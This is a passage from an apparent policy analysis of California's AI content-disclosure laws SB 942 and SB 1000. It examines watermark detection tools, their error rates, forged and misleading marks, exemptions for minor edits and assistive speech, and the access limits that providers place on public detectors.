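*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes other risks from the report. A state could collect an activist photographer's credentials over several months and work out their movements from the times and places, even if no single file revealed much. Checking a file can leave a record of who checked it. A government could also require journalists to register their identity before their work can have a valid credential, without any change to C2PA's specification.

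SB 1000 deals with some of this. The mandatory disclosure doesn't include the user's name. A provider's tool can show personal information only if the person has expressly agreed, after a warning that they can't retract it from copies already in circulation. The 2024 text had no exception for consent, so the new rule is slightly looser, though it helps photographers who want credit for their work. Providers also can't keep personal information about the tool's users beyond what they strictly need to comply.

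But these limits apply only to the provider and its verification tool. Anyone could open the filmmaker's clip in another C2PA reader and see her name, and SB 1000 doesn't stop an editing program from adding it by default. SB 942 encourages more software to support the format that exposed her, though it didn't cause her problem, since she used no AI and the law gives nobody a reason to add her name. Microsoft has released a prototype that protects the identity of whoever signs a credential, but that probably wouldn't help someone whose name is written in the record itself.

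## What a detection tool can and cannot show

The detection tool that SB 942 requires only has to show whether a particular provider's system made or altered a picture. Someone who sees a suspicious picture usually wants to know whether any AI made it, which is much harder to determine. Some critics of the bill in 2024 judged the tool by how badly software does at this harder task.

### Reading a mark and guessing from appearance

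The alternative to reading a provider's mark is a classifier, which developers train on large collections of AI-made and genuine files to detect statistical traces of AI generation. People can use it on pictures from any generator, including one that leaves no mark, but the result is always an estimate.

Classifiers have performed unevenly in recent tests. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photos related to the US-Iran war through five of them. ScamAI called six of the photos AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. Fifteen photos are too few to show that the best two are reliable, because a classifier that wrongly flags one genuine photo in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time. According to The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), The New York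 Times found that many detectors quickly spotted one fake image but struggled with more complex ones. ChatGPT failed to recognise a picture it had made moments earlier. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the real cases its response team analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality.

In 2024, Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the California Assembly that one detector had flagged sections of the US Constitution as probably AI-generated, and that such tools were "not accurate enough to be relied on as evidence of anything". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that SB 942 only required providers to recognise their own output. That is easier, because a provider can look for its own mark or search its own records.

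SB 942 did not require any provider to detect content made with a different company's tools, and the platform duties that AB 853 later added cover only provenance data in a recognised format. This also answers TechNet, which told two Assembly committees in June 2024 that nobody could "accurately and reliably" detect content made with another company's tools. For unmarked content, that was a fair description of classifiers, and it largely still is.

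Companies can also recognise each other's content if they share a mark. Google's SynthID Detector, a website open to everyone since 6 October 2026, detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). TechNet's objection now applies mainly to files with no readable mark.

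### Hits that are wrong by chance

A few unmarked files will score above a watermark detector's threshold by chance. Google says in its guidance that this happens in very rare cases. How much it matters depends on what share of the files people check carry a mark.

Suppose software checks a million files with a detector that finds 99.72% of marked files and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. Google's researchers reported these rates for SynthID-O under harsh editing.

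| | If 10% of the files carry the mark | If 0.1% of the files carry the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Marked files | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct hits | 99,720 | about 997 |
| Unmarked files | 900,000 | 999,000 |
| False hits | 900 | 999 |
| Share of hits that are right | about 99% | about 50% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A newsroom that checks only suspicious pictures is probably closer to the left-hand column, and a company that scans an archive of old photographs is probably closer to the right-hand one, where a flagged picture is no more likely to be AI-generated than real.

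The researchers chose the 0.1% rate to compare watermarks, and Google may run its public detector at a much stricter one. If the detector wrongly flagged only one unmarked file in a million, the archive would produce about one false hit, and nearly every hit would be right. But the documents Rijo reviewed about the public detector give no error rates, so users can't tell how often it wrongly flags unmarked files. Google says people make about a million verification requests a day through its products. If most of those files were unmarked, a 0.1% rate would mean hundreds of false hits daily.

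SB 1000 requires providers to collect user feedback on how well their detection tools work and use it to improve them, but it doesn't require them to measure or publish error rates. TechNet complained in 2026 that the bill relied too heavily on feedback because it restricted the operational data companies could use for improvements. The restriction may slow some fixes, but a provider can measure both kinds of error on its own files without keeping anything the public uploads.

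### Forged marks

Some misleading hits are deliberate. In 2024 and again in 2026, Assembly staff described an easy way to produce one, which is to have an image generator copy a real picture. Suppose a photographer takes a genuine picture of a police officer hitting a protester. Someone who wants to discredit it uploads it to a generator, asks for the same picture back, and posts the copy. The copy carries the provider's watermark, so anyone who checks it gets a hit.

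The detector is correct that the provider's system processed the file, so a lower false positive rate wouldn't help. A forger can also imitate a watermark without using the provider's system. TechNet pointed out in 2024 that the Maryland researchers had inserted fake marks into images.

SB 1000 partly addresses the copy-machine trick by not requiring providers to mark content that their system has altered only by "minor modification", so a picture that comes back unchanged or merely resized needs no mark. But the law doesn't forbid marking such a picture, and a provider that wanted to leave the mark off would have to compare each upload with the output. The forger can also ask for a small change that isn't on the list of minor ones, such as removing a street sign, and then the provider must mark the picture.

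In that case the new requirement to state whether the system "created or altered" the content is more useful. An accurate result would show that AI altered the photograph, which is much less damaging than suggesting that AI invented it. But it wouldn't show that only the street sign had changed, because in August 2024 lawmakers dropped the requirement to identify the altered parts.

SB 1000 addresses imitation watermarks only through the new words "or tamper with", which clearly cover changing an existing disclosure but less clearly cover adding a fake one to a file that has none. Providers that keep records have a practical defence, because a made-up identifier would match no record and one copied from a real AI picture would lead to the record of a different picture. A C2PA signature is harder to imitate because the forger would need the provider's secret key.

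### Genuine marks on honest content

A viewer can also draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine, accurate mark. OpenAI's help page says that a hit on its verification tool means an OpenAI tool probably processed the file. A hit doesn't show how much of the content the tool generated, whether the content is accurate, or who made it. An earlier version of the page said, less carefully, that a hit meant OpenAI's tools had generated the image.

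The exclusion for minor modifications keeps some harmless edits from producing a hit. According to the text published by CalMatters, it covers:

- changes to brightness, contrast, colour or saturation
- sharpening
- resizing, scaling and cropping
- converting the file to another format
- removing noise, including background noise in audio.

It applies to what the provider's system does to someone's content. If a user crops an AI-created picture, the picture still counts as AI-created.

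The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) objected to this exclusion in its letter on SB 1000, and noted that the bill defines the term by listing editing techniques. But a listed technique can change what a file means. Cropping can remove an attacker's knife from a photo, and noise removal can erase a quiet background voice from a recording. The EU's marking rule instead exempts assistance with standard editing that doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* (2026).

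The EU test handles the knife example better, but software can't easily apply it because doing so requires judging what matters in the picture. California's list is easier to build into a product. Using the list also seems to lose fairly little, since anyone can make the same crop in an ordinary editing program that the law doesn't cover.

The "created or altered" field should reduce misunderstandings about edits beyond the list if it stays readable. A Content Credential can include the field, but OpenAI says that one of its signals alone doesn't show whether its tools generated the content or only edited it. If a screenshot has removed the credential, the user may not be able to learn which from the watermark. The field needs only one bit and SynthID-O carries 136, so a provider using a similar watermark would struggle to argue that including the field isn't technically feasible.

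Disability Rights California raised the case of people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy, who may use AI voice tools in place of natural speech. The words are theirs, but a mark could lead listeners to treat the speech as synthetic and might reveal that the speaker has a disability. The group asked for an exemption for assistive audio. Becker worried that bad actors would use an exemption to avoid marking, so he instead proposed a field stating that the system is mainly assistive technology, according to a June 2026 report by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

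The final law postpones the problem by exempting systems designed primarily as assistive technology until 1 January 2029, when the field becomes mandatory. Until then, a provider that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 a day, ten times the ordinary penalty. The field addresses the concern that listeners will mistake a person's own words for an AI's, but it worsens the privacy concern because it explicitly discloses what the mark might only have implied. The delay doesn't help disabled people who use general voice-cloning services, because those services aren't designed primarily for assistance.

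### What a clean result means

A detection tool may find no mark in a file that AI made. OpenAI says the file may have been made before the marks were introduced, it may come from a product that doesn't add them, or editing may have removed them. An audio clip can also be too short, and OpenAI recommends 10 to 60 seconds. An image may have come from another company's AI.

A clean result, meaning that the tool found no mark, is some evidence that a file is authentic, but far from proof. Suppose that AI made 300 of 1,000 files, and that 150 of those carry a mark the tool can read. Ignoring the rare false hit, 850 files come back clean, and 150 of them, or about 18%, are AI-made, compared with 30% of all the files. If the tool recognised only one small company's mark and could read just 30 of the 300, 970 files would come back clean and about 28% of them would be AI-made. A clean result would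 then be almost no evidence of authenticity.

This supports half of Becker's case against visible labels. He argued in 2026 that they create a "binary signal", in which people treat labelled content as suspect and unlabelled content as authentic, whether or not that is justified. The illustration shows why unlabelled content cannot be assumed authentic, and the photograph with the missing street sign shows why labelled content may not deserve suspicion.

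But hidden marks will have the same problem once platforms start showing them in 2027, since some files will have them and others won't. Becker's argument doesn't really answer CITED's objection that visible labels are the easiest for consumers to use. Careful wording, such as "AI altered this picture" or "no mark found, which doesn't mean it is authentic", would reduce misunderstanding as much in a visible label as in a detection result. His better argument for hidden marks is that they can link to details that wouldn't fit in a label.

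### The tools in use in 2026

Indicator and WITNESS tested the available tools when the law took effect in August 2026. They chose 13 companies that met California's traffic threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and Midjourney, and ran 243 tests. Seven companies didn't appear to have a dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image its own generator made, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. A report by Gonzalez in the trade publication Compliance Week gives the same figures, but it relies on this test.

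The missing tools are the more serious legal problem. The duty to provide a tool has never had a feasibility condition, so a company that has no tool can't defend itself by saying the technology isn't ready. A tool that misses some images may still comply, because the law sets no minimum accuracy. SB 1000 has since made compliance easier by letting companies direct users to someone else's tool, if that tool meets the law's requirements and can read their marks. This matters most for the small providers that the law now covers.

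More tools appeared over the summer and autumn. EBU Spotlight (2026), published by the European Broadcasting Union, and Antipov's *Детектор сказал «не ИИ». Почему верить ему нельзя* (2026), a Russian guide to the tools, describe several of them:

| Company | Files checked | Marks read | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI's credentials and SynthID marks | Doesn't support video |
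| Meta | Images, video, audio | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Reuters found that it missed some cropped images |
| TikTok | Images, video | C2PA data and watermarks from its parent company's apps | Still a preview |
| Midjourney | Images | Its own hidden mark | Saving or publishing a picture again easily removes the mark |
| ElevenLabs | Audio | Its own SynthID marks, with a classifier as backup | Doesn't check other companies' audio |

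Midjourney has a detection tool, but Tech Times could find no Content Credentials or watermark in Midjourney's pictures when the law took effect. ComplexDiscovery cautions that such a report doesn't establish a violation. Still, a mark that disappears when someone saves the picture again probably doesn't count as "extraordinarily difficult to remove".

OpenAI previewed its tool for images in May 2026 and added audio and automated access on 31 July, two days before the law took effect, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The tool gives no verdict when it finds no signal. It can't check old videos from Sora, OpenAI's discontinued video generator, though people can still come across them.

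OpenAI's tool looks for SynthID marks in OpenAI's files, so Google's website is no longer the only place to check for them. That gives Google a somewhat better argument that SynthID is interoperable. But a tool that reads one company's SynthID marks may not read another's. Antipov reports that Google's Gemini chatbot recognised only Google's own marks, unlike the SynthID Detector website.

### Public access and its risks

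A public detector also helps people who want to remove watermarks, because they can check each attempt. Without one, they would have to guess, and would probably damage the picture more than necessary. A program making thousands of checks would find the smallest change that works much faster than a person checking by hand.

SB 1000 allows this by letting providers put "reasonable limitations" on access to counter demonstrable risks to their AI system or malicious use of the tool. A daily limit seems to fit that description well. It slows automated attacks while barely affecting a journalist or a parent with a few suspicious pictures. It wouldn't stop a patient person working on one important fake, but closing the tool to the public to stop them would defeat its purpose.

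Google's restrictions are harder to reconcile with the law. Google requires users to sign in on its website, sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. Under SB 1000, a provider can't make access depend on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply. Google would have to argue that it needs accounts to enforce its limits. The law also requires the tool to support ways to use it without visiting the provider's website, "including an application programming interface" to which other software can send requests.

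The ban on the website would be lawful if Google elsewhere offered the kind of interface the law names. Google has built SynthID checks into Gemini and its Chrome browser, which save people a visit to the website, but it isn't clear that either qualifies. If Google has nothing else, it would have to defend the ban as a reasonable limitation, which is harder to do for a complete ban than for a cap.

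A cap can work, as it does for OpenAI's free interface, which has default limits for everyone and higher ones for approved users such as newsrooms, fact-checkers and regulators. OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved research and similar institutions. California's law doesn't cover text, but if it allowed the same restriction for image detectors, few ordinary people could check images.
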